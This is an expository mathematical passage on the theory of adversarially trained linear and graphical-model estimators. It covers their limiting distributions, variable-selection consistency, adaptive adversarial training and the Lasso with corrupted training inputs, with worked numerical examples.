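Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, keep p fixed and let the radius shrink as $\delta = a\,n^{-b}$, where a and b are positive constants. The limit of the estimation error depends on whether b is above, at or below 1/2.

To derive it for b = 1/2, substitute $\beta = \beta^* + u/\sqrt n$ into half the training loss, subtract the value at β\*, and multiply by n. The squared error contributes a quadratic function of u. The penalty $\delta\hat m\|\beta\|_1$ contributes two terms, because moving β changes both the norm and the mean absolute residual $\hat m$. The penalty in $\delta^2$ disappears in the limit. In the linear model, $\sqrt n(\hat\beta - \beta^*)$ then converges in distribution to the minimiser of

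$$V(u) = \tfrac12 u^\top\Sigma u - G^\top u + a r\Big(\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_j)\,u_j + \sum_{j\notin S}|u_j|\Big) + a\|\beta^*\|_1 K^\top u .$$

Here G is normal with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma$, r is the mean absolute noise, and $K = -E[\mathrm{sign}(w)\,x]$ is the gradient of the mean absolute residual at β\*. The vector K is zero when the noise is symmetric about zero for every input. Without the last term, the limit is the one that Knight and Fu derived in 2000 for a Lasso with penalty $ar/\sqrt n$.

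| Radius | Size of the error | Limit of the rescaled error |
|---|---|---|
| b > 1/2 | $1/\sqrt n$ | Normal, the same as for least squares |
| b = 1/2 | $1/\sqrt n$ | Minimiser of V |
| b < 1/2 | $n^{-b}$ | Minimiser of V without the term in G, a fixed vector |

When b is above 1/2, the attack is too weak to affect the limit, and every irrelevant variable gets a small nonzero coefficient. When b is below 1/2, the penalty dominates the sampling noise, so the error converges more slowly but its limit is not random.

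### Exact zeros with positive probability

At b = 1/2, Xie and Huo prove that the limiting distribution of the irrelevant coefficients has positive probability at exactly zero. The optimality conditions for V give this probability. Let $v_j$ be the part of the variance of $x_j$ that the relevant variables do not explain, and let $\theta_j = \Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)$, the quantity that the irrepresentable condition bounds. If K = 0, the limit leaves out every irrelevant variable when

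$$|Z_j + a r\,\theta_j| \le a r \quad\text{for all } j \notin S,$$

where $Z_j$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 v_j$. This event has positive probability whatever $\theta_j$ is, and for finite a its probability is below one. In the three-variable example with Gaussian noise, it gives these probabilities of leaving out x₃:

| δ | c = 0.45 | c = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.52 | 0.45 |
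| $5/\sqrt n$ | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| $10/\sqrt n$ | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| $20/\sqrt n$ | 0.98 | 0.006 |

A positive probability at zero is therefore a much weaker property than selection consistency. It holds at c = 0.55, where the irrepresentable condition fails and the chance of leaving out x₃ is never above 45 per cent. With more irrelevant variables, the chance of excluding all of them falls quickly. The linear simulation of Xie and Huo has ten independent variables, seven of them irrelevant. When b = 1/2, the radius is $1/\sqrt n$ and the limiting probability of excluding all seven is about 2 per cent.

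The probabilities in the table are also the limits of the probabilities that a coefficient is exactly zero. This doesn't follow from the limiting distribution alone, which can have positive probability at zero even if the coefficients are tiny but never zero. The kink in the ℓ1 norm rules this out. A variable with a nonzero coefficient must satisfy its optimality condition with equality, but when the limit excludes the variable, the condition almost surely holds as a strict inequality.

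### Why other attack norms give no exact zeros

For an ℓr attack with r strictly between 1 and infinity, the penalty contains the dual norm $\|\beta\|_q$, where 1/r + 1/q = 1 and q > 1. This norm is differentiable at every nonzero β, and its derivative with respect to any zero coefficient is zero. Making an irrelevant coefficient slightly nonzero therefore does not change the penalty to first order. Xie and Huo show that the rescaled error has a normal limit when b ≥ 1/2, so the limit equals zero with probability zero.

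A sparse limit is not enough to detect sparsity from the estimates. When the inputs are independent and the attacks are ℓ2 with b < 1/2, the limiting vector is proportional to β\* and exactly zero on every irrelevant variable. The estimates for those variables are still nonzero, because there is no kink to hold them at zero against sampling noise.

### Larger radii can select correctly

Xie and Huo conclude that b = 1/2 is the only choice that recovers sparsity. For b < 1/2, they argue that the limit is not random and so cannot have positive probability at zero. Their proof that adversarial training is inconsistent for variable selection at every b relies on the same step. But a nonrandom limit can have coordinates equal to zero, and those coordinates are zero with probability one.

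Whether the irrelevant coordinates are zero follows from V. What comes next is a derivation from the published limit, not a theorem in the paper. Drop the term in G and suppose that the minimiser is zero outside S. The conditions for the relevant variables give

$$u_S = -a\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\left(r\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S) + \|\beta^*\|_1 K_S\right).$$

An irrelevant coordinate stays at zero if the slope of the smooth terms in its direction is at most ar in absolute value. Substituting $u_S$ and dividing by ar gives

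$$\left|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S) + \frac{\|\beta^*\|_1}{r}\left(\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}K_S - K_j\right)\right| \le 1 .$$

With K = 0, this is the irrepresentable condition for Σ, without its slack. If the inequality is strict for every irrelevant variable, the estimated coefficients of these variables are all exactly zero with probability tending to one, because the gap between the two sides of each optimality condition is of order δ, whereas sampling noise is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The estimates of the relevant coefficients converge to their nonzero true values, so the probability of recovering S exactly tends to one.

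This agrees with the classical theory. Zhao and Yu proved for fixed p that, under the irrepresentable condition, the Lasso is sign consistent when λ goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ by some power of n. In *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (2006), Zou proved that selection is inconsistent when $\sqrt n\,\lambda$ stays bounded, and derived a fixed limit for penalties that shrink more slowly. He showed that selection with these slower penalties can be consistent only if a version of the irrepresentable condition holds for some choice of signs.

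The choice of b therefore involves a trade-off between estimation and selection. A radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives the best estimation rate but not consistent selection, while a radius that shrinks more slowly can select correctly but increases the bias. When the slack is small, correct selection can require a very large sample. At c = 0.45, by the formula behind the table, $\sqrt n\,\delta$ must be about 16 to exclude x₃ with 95 per cent probability. This takes about 16 million samples with $\delta = n^{-1/3}$ and roughly 60,000 with $\delta = n^{-1/4}$. At c = 0.55, the coefficient of x₃ converges to about 0.20σδ, so no exponent below 1/2 makes selection consistent.

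### When the gradient term matters

The term in K, which has no counterpart in the Lasso, matters when the noise has mean zero for every input but its median depends on the inputs. At c = 0.45, let the noise be 1 − E when x₃ is positive and E − 1 when x₃ is negative, where E is exponential with mean one. The noise has mean zero and variance one for every input. It is usually positive when x₃ is positive, so a small positive coefficient on x₃ lowers the mean absolute residual and with it the adversarial penalty. The left side of the condition rises from 0.9 to about 1.24, and adversarial training selects x₃. The left side of the Lasso condition stays at 0.9 because it involves only covariances. Reversing the skew lowers the left side of the adversarial condition to about 0.56.

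Noise like this is a special case, but K is also nonzero in logistic regression. The theorem of Xie and Huo covers logistic regression and other generalised linear models, with the second derivative of the expected loss in place of Σ. For Gaussian inputs, however, the extra term cancels, and the condition again reduces to the irrepresentable condition for the covariance matrix of the inputs.

### Adaptive adversarial training

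Xie and Huo propose a two-step procedure that selects consistently even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

1. Fit the model without an adversary, which in linear regression means ordinary least squares. Call the result $\tilde\beta$.
2. Run adversarial training with a separate limit for each variable, $|\Delta_j| \le \delta/|\tilde\beta_j|$.

The worst-case error of a sample becomes

$$|y - x^\top\beta| + \delta\sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|} .$$

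These are the weights of the adaptive Lasso, which Zou introduced to solve the same problem. A relevant variable has a first-step coefficient near its true value, so its perturbation limit shrinks in proportion to δ. An irrelevant variable has a first-step coefficient of order $1/\sqrt n$, so its limit is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. For example, with n = 1,000, $\delta = n^{-2/3} = 0.01$, σ = 1 and independent inputs with unit variance, the adversary may move a variable with a coefficient of 1 by about 0.01 standard deviations and a typical irrelevant variable by about 0.5.

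The procedure does not need the irrepresentable condition because it no longer penalizes all variables equally. At c = 0.55, ignoring sampling noise, the procedure excludes x₃ if the penalty on x₃ is at least 1.1 times the penalty on the relevant variables. The ratio of the penalties is about $1/|\tilde\beta_3|$, which grows without limit. For σ = 1 and $\delta = n^{-2/3}$, the probability of excluding x₃ under the limiting formulas is roughly 94 per cent for n = 100 and 99 per cent for n = 1,000.

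Xie and Huo prove that selection is consistent for every b strictly between 0 and 1. Because b is below 1, the penalty on irrelevant variables, of order $n^{1/2-b}$, eventually exceeds the sampling noise. If b is also above 1/2, the penalty on relevant variables is too small to bias the limiting distribution of their coefficient estimates, which is the same as for least squares on the true support.

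For the ten-variable design with three relevant variables, the total squared error is about $10\sigma^2/n$ for least squares, $6.5\sigma^2/n$ for ordinary adversarial training with $\delta = 1/\sqrt n$, and $3\sigma^2/n$ for the adaptive version. These figures come from the limiting distributions and assume the true coefficients stay fixed as n grows. A relevant variable with a small coefficient gets the same heavy penalty as an irrelevant one. With independent inputs, the adaptive version drops a variable when the absolute value of its first-step estimate, $|\tilde\beta_j|$, is below about $\sqrt{0.8\,\sigma\delta}$. In the example with n = 1,000, this cutoff is 0.09, almost three times the estimate's standard error.

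The step-two perturbations are better understood as a way to select variables than as a model of a real attacker. They allow large changes to variables the model will ignore and smaller changes to variables on which the outcome depends more strongly.

The first step also limits the method to problems where least squares works, which excludes p > n. Xie and Huo remark that any first-step estimate that converges to β\* is sufficient. For b > 1/2, convergence alone is not enough, because the penalty on an irrelevant variable exceeds the noise only if its first-step coefficient shrinks faster than $n^{1/2-b}$. Zou states the corresponding requirement for the adaptive Lasso. Zhou, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) show in *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* that restricted eigenvalue conditions are sufficient for a two-stage adaptive Lasso to select variables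 consistently in high dimensions. A similar result for adaptive adversarial training is plausible, but Xie and Huo leave the high-dimensional case open.

### A high-dimensional theorem for precision matrices

The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$. For Gaussian variables, $\Theta_{jk} = 0$ means that $x_j$ and $x_k$ are independent given all the other variables. In the regression of $x_j$ on all the others, the coefficient of $x_k$ is $-\Theta_{jk}/\Theta_{jj}$, so finding the zeros of $\Theta$ amounts to solving $p$ selection problems, one for each variable. The nonzero off-diagonal entries are called edges because they can be drawn as links in a graph.

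Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, estimates Θ by minimising

$$-\log\det C + \frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\delta}(x_i+\Delta)^\top C\,(x_i+\Delta)$$

over positive definite matrices C. Without the perturbation, this is maximum likelihood. The inner maximum is NP-hard to compute, so Xie replaces it with an upper bound that moves the absolute values inside the sums. Leaving the diagonal without a penalty, as the selection theorem does, the problem becomes

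$$\min_{C}\; -\log\det C + \frac1n\sum_i x_i^\top C x_i + \sum_{j\ne k}\hat\lambda_{jk}|C_{jk}|, \qquad \hat\lambda_{jk} = \delta(\hat\omega_j+\hat\omega_k)+\delta^2,$$

where $\hat\omega_j$ is the mean absolute value of $x_j$ in the sample.

The sparsity comes from this replacement. For small δ, the exact inner maximum adds a penalty of about $2\delta\,E\|Cx\|_1$. Averaging over x smooths out the kinks, so the penalty has a gradient at Θ. Xie's limit theorem shows that, for $\delta = a/\sqrt n$, the exact estimator is asymptotically normal and has no probability mass at zero. The estimator from the replacement problem does have positive probability at zero wherever $\Theta_{jk} = 0$. The selection theorem therefore applies to a penalised likelihood derived from the attack, not to full adversarial training.

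### The scale-adaptive incoherence condition

Let T contain the pairs (j, k) with $\Theta_{jk}\ne0$, including the diagonal pairs. Let Γ be the matrix whose entry for the pairs (j, k) and (l, m) is $\Sigma_{jl}\Sigma_{km}$, and define $A = \Gamma_{T^cT}\Gamma_{TT}^{-1}$. Each row of A belongs to an absent edge and measures how well the entries in T can reproduce it, much as $\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ did for an irrelevant variable. The classical condition for an equal penalty on all entries and Xie's scale-adaptive version are

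$$\max_{e\notin T}\sum_{t\in T}|A_{et}| \le 1-\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{e\notin T}\sum_{t\in T}|A_{et}|\frac{\lambda^*_t}{\lambda^*_e}\le 1-\eta ,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the population version of $\hat\lambda$ and is zero on the diagonal. A true edge with a small penalty relative to an absent edge then counts for less.

Xie shows that an upper bound on the left side grows like the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations under the classical condition, but only like the ratio itself under the new one. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that the new condition is weaker in a given problem, and a small example shows that either condition can be the weaker one.

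Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a chain in which x₁ and x₃ are linked only through x₂, and let neighbouring variables have correlation ρ. The absent edge is the pair (1, 3). If the standard deviations are σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, the nonzero entries in its row of A are

$$\rho\frac{\sigma_3}{\sigma_2}, \qquad \rho\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}, \qquad -\rho^2\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_3}{\sigma_2^2}$$

for the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 2). For small δ, the two left sides are:

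| Standard deviations of (x₁, x₂, x₃) | ρ | Classical | Scale-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 4.20 | 0.85 |
| (1, 10, 1) | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| (1, 10, 1) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Measuring x₁ in units ten times smaller breaks the classical condition but not the scale-adaptive one, which is the improvement Xie describes. In the last row, the scale-adaptive condition fails while the classical one holds. The large scale of x₂ raises the penalties on both true edges, and shrinking those edges creates a false one between x₁ and x₃.

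A simpler remedy is to divide every variable by its standard deviation first, which restores the values in the top row for ρ = 0.3 whatever the original units. Rescaling $x_j$ and $x_k$ divides $\Theta_{jk}$ by the product of the two scaling factors, so a penalty proportional to $\sigma_j\sigma_k$ would not depend on the units. The adversarial penalty is proportional to $\sigma_j+\sigma_k$, so it corrects only part of the problem.

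### The radius and sample size in the theorem

Under the scale-adaptive condition, Xie proves that for $\delta = C\sqrt{\log p/n}$ the estimate contains no false edges and every entry is within order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ of its true value. If every true edge exceeds twice the error bound, all the signs are correct too. The constant C is proportional to 1/η and increases with the largest standard deviation. The sample size must be at least of order

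$$d^2\log p,$$

where d is the largest number of nonzero entries in a row of Θ, including the diagonal. The proof extends the primal-dual witness to penalties that differ between entries and depend on the data. The sample must be large enough for each $\hat\omega_j$ to be close to its population value, and for the error in approximating the log-determinant by a quadratic function to stay within the slack.

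The constants are probably far too pessimistic. As the slack $\eta$ goes to zero, the required sample size grows like $\eta^{-8}$, so halving a small slack multiplies the sample size by about 256. Much of this growth arises because the proof crudely bounds the $\delta^2$ part of the penalty as if it were as large as the part linear in $\delta$. Keeping the $\delta^2$ part as a lower-order term would reduce the growth to about $\eta^{-4}$.

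Xie notes that the fixed-p limit and the high-dimensional theorem both require a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$. The factor $\sqrt{\log p}$ matters, however, because the theorem's success probability is at least $1 - 4p^{2-\tau}$ for a chosen τ > 2, and for a fixed τ this bound tends to one only if p grows. If p is also fixed, $\sqrt n\,\delta$ stays constant and a positive chance of a false edge remains, as in the regression limit.

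The paper's simulations use much smaller samples than the theorem would require. In one model, each of 30 variables is linked to the nearest two on either side, and five of the variables are on a scale ten times larger. With n = 40, the method finds 11.5 per cent of the true edges, compared with 9.6 per cent for an equal penalty on standardised data. The method's accuracy is 87.9 per cent, but an empty graph would score 86.9 per cent.

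### Plain regression in high dimensions

No equivalent theorem for ordinary linear regression appears to have been published. Xie and Huo's high-dimensional analysis bounds only the prediction error, and their later paper on limiting distributions lists a primal-dual witness proof as future work.

For Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian noise, such a proof looks feasible. The following is a sketch, not a published result. Solve the ℓ∞ adversarial problem on the variables in S only, and let $q_i = |\hat r_i| + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1$ be the worst-case error of sample i, where $\hat r_i$ is its residual. Write $\bar q$ for the mean of the $q_i$ and $q_{\mathrm{rms}}$ for their root mean square. With $s_i$ as the sign of the residual, the optimality conditions for the relevant variables are

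$$\frac1n\sum_i q_i s_i x_{ij} = \delta\bar q\, z_j, \qquad j\in S,$$

where $z_j$ is the sign of a nonzero coefficient and lies between −1 and 1 for a zero one. An irrelevant variable stays out if the left side, computed for that variable, is less than $\delta\bar q$ in absolute value.

Now split each irrelevant variable into its regression on the relevant ones and a remainder. For Gaussian inputs, the remainder is independent of the relevant variables and of the noise, and hence of all the $q_i$ and $s_i$. Dividing by $\delta\bar q$ turns the requirement into

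$$\left|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}z_S + N_j\right| < 1,$$

where, given the relevant variables and the noise, $N_j$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\frac{q_{\mathrm{rms}}}{\bar q}\,\sqrt{\frac{v_j}{n\,\delta^2}} .$$

Mutual incoherence keeps the first term at or below 1 − η, as it does for the Lasso. The residual signs, which seemed to complicate the proof, affect only the size of the noise. Their effect is limited because $q_{\mathrm{rms}}/\bar q$ is at most about 1.25 when s is small compared with n. The residual vector is then a combination of s + 1 independent Gaussian directions, and every such combination has a mean absolute value of about 0.80 times its root mean square. If the variables have unit variance, no irrelevant variable enters with high probability once δ is slightly above

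$$\frac{1.25}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(p-s)}{n}} .$$

For p = 1,000, n = 500 and ten relevant independent variables, this gives a radius of about 0.21, compared with the 0.67 that the prediction-error theorem prescribed.

The sketch also shows that the relevant variables are selected if s and their coefficients are fixed and $\log p/n$ goes to zero, because the problem restricted to S then converges to the true coefficients. Together the two parts would give selection consistency with p growing almost exponentially in n. If s grows too, the proof also needs a bound on the largest error in any relevant coefficient. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the remainder may depend on the relevant variables even when it is uncorrelated with them, so its covariance with the residual signs need not average to zero.

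## Selection proofs when the training inputs are corrupted

The selection results so far assume that the learner sees the true inputs $x_i$. With corrupted training data, the learner sees only $\tilde x_i = x_i + \Delta_i$ but still wants to recover the true support $S$. Most of the theory for this setting concerns the ordinary Lasso, run on the corrupted inputs as if they were accurate. Statisticians who study measurement error call this the naive Lasso.

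### Two ways to bring in an irrelevant variable

In the three-variable example with c = 0.45, the Lasso on clean inputs leaves out x₃ at every λ. Now let independent noise of variance 0.25 contaminate x₁ and x₂, and let the sample be infinite. The noise raises the variance of each recorded variable from 1 to 1.25. It does not change their covariances with y, which are 1, or with x₃, which are 0.45. If the Lasso selects only the recorded x₁ and x₂, it gives each a coefficient of (1 − λ)/1.25, and the covariance of x₃ with the residual is

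$$0.9 - 0.9\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1.25} = 0.18 + 0.72\lambda .$$

x₃ stays out of the model only if this quantity does not exceed λ, which requires λ to be at least 0.64. At λ = 0.64, the relevant coefficients shrink from 1 to 0.29.

The noise adds the constant 0.18. The recorded x₁ and x₂ no longer account for the whole signal, and x₃ helps predict the missing part because it correlates with the true x₁ and x₂. More data do not remove this link. As λ goes to zero, the estimate converges to (0.70, 0.70, 0.27).

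The irrepresentable condition is not to blame here. Its left side, computed from the recorded variables, falls from 0.9 to 0.72, because the noise weakens the correlations. What has changed is that λ no longer cancels. For noise of variance v the smallest penalty that excludes x₃ is 0.9v/(0.1 + v):

| Noise variance v | Smallest λ that excludes x₃ | Relevant coefficients at that λ |
|---|---|---|
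| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The smallest penalty that excludes x₃ stays below 1, the value at which all coefficients become zero, so some λ recovers S at any noise level. This depends on the two relevant coefficients being equal. With true coefficients (1, 0.4, 0) and v = 0.25, excluding x₃ requires λ to be at least 0.45, but selecting both x₁ and x₂ without x₃ requires λ to be below 0.4. No penalty therefore recovers S, whereas on clean inputs every λ below 0.4 does.

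An adversary can also add a(x₁ + x₂) to x₃ without changing the relevant variables. This raises the covariance of x₃ with each relevant variable from 0.45 to 0.45 + a, so the irrepresentable condition becomes 2(0.45 + a) < 1, which holds only for a < 0.05. If the learner standardises the variables first, dividing by the larger standard deviation of the altered x₃ reduces these covariances, and the limit rises to about 0.095. Without standardising, a = 0.1 gives x₃ the same covariances with the relevant variables as c = 0.55, and the Lasso cannot recover S at any positive λ.

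A perturbation proportional to x₁ + x₂ is unbounded when the inputs are Gaussian. An ℓ∞-bounded version moves x₃ by exactly δ, up when x₁ + x₂ is positive and down when it is negative. This adds about 0.56δ to the covariance of x₃ with each of x₁ and x₂, so a radius of δ = 0.089 is enough to break the condition without standardisation.

### Selection conditions from the theory of measurement error

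Both failures follow from one formula. In terms of the recorded inputs, the model is

$$y_i = \tilde x_i^\top\beta^* + \left(w_i - \Delta_i^\top\beta^*\right).$$

When the inputs are corrupted, the responses still follow a linear model with coefficients $\beta^*$, but the noise now includes $-\Delta_i^\top\beta^*$, which usually correlates with the recorded inputs. The Lasso proofs require the covariance between the noise and the inputs to average to nearly zero, and this correlation prevents that.

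Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the recorded inputs, and let $h_j = \tilde\Sigma_{jS}\tilde\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contain the coefficients from regressing the recorded $x_j$ on the recorded relevant variables. Repeating the derivation of the irrepresentable condition on an infinite sample gives

$$\left|\,h_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S) + \frac{e_j}{\lambda}\right| \le 1, \qquad e_j = \left(h_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x_S,\Delta_S) - \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x_j,\Delta_S)\right)\beta^*_S .$$

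The first term is the usual irrepresentable condition for the recorded inputs. The second is the residual link, where $e_j$ is the covariance between $\tilde x_j$ and the part of y that the recorded relevant variables do not explain. With noise on x₁ and x₂, the two terms are 0.72 and 0.18/λ. When the adversary alters only x₃, $\Delta_S$ is zero, so $e_3$ is zero and the alteration affects only the first term.

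Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, derive the sample version of this inequality as a necessary condition for exact recovery when the outcome has no noise of its own. They study Gaussian inputs with Gaussian measurement errors that are independent of them. Let $\Sigma_\Delta$ be the covariance matrix of the errors. In this model, two conditions on the covariances make the naive Lasso sign consistent:

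- The irrepresentable condition holds for the recorded inputs, with some slack.
- The errors satisfy $\tilde\Sigma_{jS}\tilde\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{\Delta,SS} = \Sigma_{\Delta,jS}$ for every irrelevant variable j, which makes every $e_j$ zero.

The theorem also requires that λ shrink at a suitable rate and that each relevant coefficient exceed the bias that the errors would cause if the learner knew S and used least squares.

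The second condition is very restrictive. It holds if the relevant and irrelevant variables are uncorrelated in both their true values and their errors, or if $\Sigma_\Delta$ is a multiple of Σ. In the example, if the errors on all three variables had covariance 0.25Σ, the Lasso would still exclude x₃ at every λ, and the estimate would converge to (0.8, 0.8, 0). Independent errors with the same variances would instead leave x₃ in the model at every λ below 0.64.

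Sørensen and colleagues illustrate the first condition with equally correlated inputs. With five relevant variables and an input correlation of 0.5, the left side of the condition is 0.83 for clean inputs. Adding errors with the same variance as the inputs lowers it to 0.63 if the errors are independent and raises it to 0.92 if they have correlation 0.9. Independent errors thus make the first condition easier to satisfy, but they violate the second, which holds in this design only if errors and inputs have the same correlation. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that the second condition is essentially necessary in large samples, since $e_j/\lambda$ diverges as λ goes to zero.

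That conclusion assumes that λ must go to zero, which is necessary for estimating β\* on clean data but not for selecting S. In the example with v = 0.25, any fixed λ between 0.64 and 1 selects S correctly on an infinite sample. This range is hard to find in practice. Cross-validation on the recorded data does not help, because x₃ improves predictions made from noisy x₁ and x₂.

The errors also leave a permanent bias in the estimate. For a fixed number of variables, Sørensen and colleagues show that the naive Lasso converges to $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\beta^*$ as λ goes to zero. If independent errors of variance v affect every variable, the limit is

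$$(\Sigma + vI)^{-1}\Sigma\beta^* .$$

This has the same form as the robust target under ℓ2 attacks, with v in place of κ. Random noise in the training inputs therefore pulls the estimate towards the coefficients that ℓ2 adversarial training would produce on clean inputs. Like the robust target, the limit is usually not sparse.

In high dimensions, the corresponding error bound is of order sλ, under a compatibility condition on the recorded inputs. It requires λ to be at least 2b in large samples, where

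$$b = \max_j\left|\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x_j,\Delta_S)\,\beta^*_S\right|$$

is the largest covariance between a recorded variable and the error $\Delta_S^\top\beta^*_S$. If b is positive and fixed, the bound does not go to zero. It still guarantees that the Lasso selects every relevant variable whose coefficient exceeds it, possibly along with irrelevant ones.

A second selection step could then remove the irrelevant variables, but the adaptive penalties used on clean data do not solve the problem. They require the first-step coefficients of irrelevant variables to go to zero. Here the coefficient of x₃ converges to 0.27, so its penalty is only about 2.6 times that of x₁ or x₂, however large the sample is.

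### A theorem for perturbations that depend on the inputs

Measurement errors are usually assumed to be independent of the inputs they distort. Maurya and Honorio (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, drop this assumption. Their adversary can choose each sample's perturbation based on that sample's clean inputs, but not on other samples. The samples are independent, and the perturbations are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable, as is true of every bounded perturbation.

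The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The perturbation has mean zero in every coordinate.
- The covariance matrix of the clean inputs is positive definite, and the clean inputs are sub-Gaussian.
- The recorded inputs satisfy mutual incoherence with slack η.
- The inverse covariance matrix of the recorded relevant variables has a largest absolute row sum G that is finite.

The mean-zero assumption rules out an attack that would reveal the support. If the adversary shifted the means of only the relevant variables, or of only the irrelevant ones, the learner could use the sample means to tell the two groups apart with on the order of log p samples. Because G is finite, the adversary cannot erase a relevant variable, for example by replacing it with zero.

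With n at least of order $s^2\log p$, the theorem requires

$$\lambda \ge \frac1\eta\,\max\left\{16\,b,\;\; 32\,q\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}},\;\; C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}\right\}.$$

Here b is the covariance defined above, and q is proportional to the standard deviation of $\Delta_S^\top\beta^*_S$ times a bound on the scale of the recorded variables. The last term deals with the ordinary outcome noise, as in the classical theory, and C depends on the covariances of the recorded inputs. With probability at least 1 − O(1/p), the Lasso then has a unique solution that contains no irrelevant variable, and each relevant coefficient is within

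$$f(\lambda) = \frac{3G}{2}\left(1+\frac\eta4\right)\lambda$$

of its true value. If every relevant coefficient is at least 2f(λ) in absolute value, all the signs are correct too, and the selected set is exactly S.

The proof is a primal-dual witness with $w - \Delta_S\beta^*_S$ in place of the noise w. It first shows that the sample version of $h_j$ keeps most of its slack. To do this, it sums the errors in the vector's s entries, each of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The sum stays below a fraction of η if n is of order $s^2\log p/\eta^2$. The proof then chooses λ so that the modified noise does not cause an irrelevant variable to be selected. The covariance between this noise and the recorded inputs has a random part, controlled by q, that shrinks as n grows. It also has a systematic part, controlled by b, that does not shrink with n.

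The same proof would need $s^2\log p$ samples even without a perturbation, so the attack does not cause the extra factor $s$. Maurya and Honorio state that $s\log p$ samples are enough when the perturbation is Gaussian. This matches the classical rate for Gaussian inputs, where the proof does not have to add up $s$ separate errors.

One step of the published proof needs a small repair. To bound the outcome-noise term, Maurya and Honorio use the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix of all irrelevant variables and treat it as close to its population value. That approximation fails when p is much larger than n. But the step only requires the variance of each variable separately, and those variances converge, so the conclusion still holds with a different C.

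### What the theorem assumes about the corrupted inputs

The incoherence assumption applies to the recorded inputs, not the clean ones. The paper marks clean quantities with a star, and the matrices in this assumption have no star. In the proof, Maurya and Honorio compare the sample covariance of the recorded inputs with its expectation and apply the assumption to that expectation. They also list η as part of the adversary's budget.

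The theorem therefore does not show that the Lasso withstands attacks on the irrepresentable condition. If the adversary adds a(x₁ + x₂) to x₃ with a above 0.05, the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. A learner also cannot check the assumption from the data, because it involves the unknown S.

The covariance in b also involves the recorded inputs. The proof expands it as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x,\Delta_S)\,\beta^*_S = \mathrm{Cov}(x,\Delta_S)\,\beta^*_S + \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta,\Delta_S)\,\beta^*_S .$$

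If the perturbation is independent of the clean inputs, the first term is zero but the second is not, because it contains the perturbation's own variance. Independent noise on the relevant variables therefore normally keeps b above zero, which prevents λ from shrinking to zero. So zero covariance between the perturbation and the clean data is not enough for the Lasso to prevail at small penalties, although the journal version, *A Theoretical Study of the Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression* (Maurya and Honorio, 2024), describes this covariance as critical to whether the Lasso or the adversary prevails.

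Maurya and Honorio single out the case in which $\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x,\Delta_S)$ is zero. Then b is zero, a penalty of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ is enough, and a larger sample can compensate for the attack as long as incoherence holds. This case includes an adversary who perturbs only irrelevant variables. It also includes one who replaces the inputs of each sample with the average over a group of samples with similar inputs, because the error is then uncorrelated with the recorded value. This kind of error, which statisticians call Berkson error, adds noise to the data without biasing the regression, so an adversary would have little reason to choose it.

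### The theorem applied to the example

With noise of variance 0.25 on x₁ and x₂, the constants are b = 0.25, η = 0.28 and G = 0.8. The theorem requires λ to be at least 16 × 0.25/0.28, or 14.3. Every coefficient is zero once λ reaches 1, so the theorem's guarantee that no irrelevant variable enters holds only because no variable enters. The theorem guarantees correct signs only if the true coefficients are at least 36.7. Larger coefficients would not meet this condition, because b grows in proportion to them.

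The exact calculation gave 0.64 instead of 14.3. For smaller noise, the two values still differ by a factor of about 18. The sign guarantee applies to coefficients of one only if v is below about 0.002, meaning the noise's standard deviation is less than 4.6 per cent of the variable's. At v = 0.002, a penalty of 0.018 already excludes x₃ and leaves the relevant coefficients at about 0.98.

Maurya and Honorio's theorem is loose partly because of its constants and partly because it uses b where the exact condition has $e_j$. For example, if the errors have covariance 0.25Σ, every $e_j$ is zero and λ can shrink as usual, but b is still 0.25. Unlike the theorem, the condition of Sørensen and colleagues accounts for this case. The theorem does, however, cover perturbations that depend on the inputs, and it gives an explicit sample size for p much larger than n.

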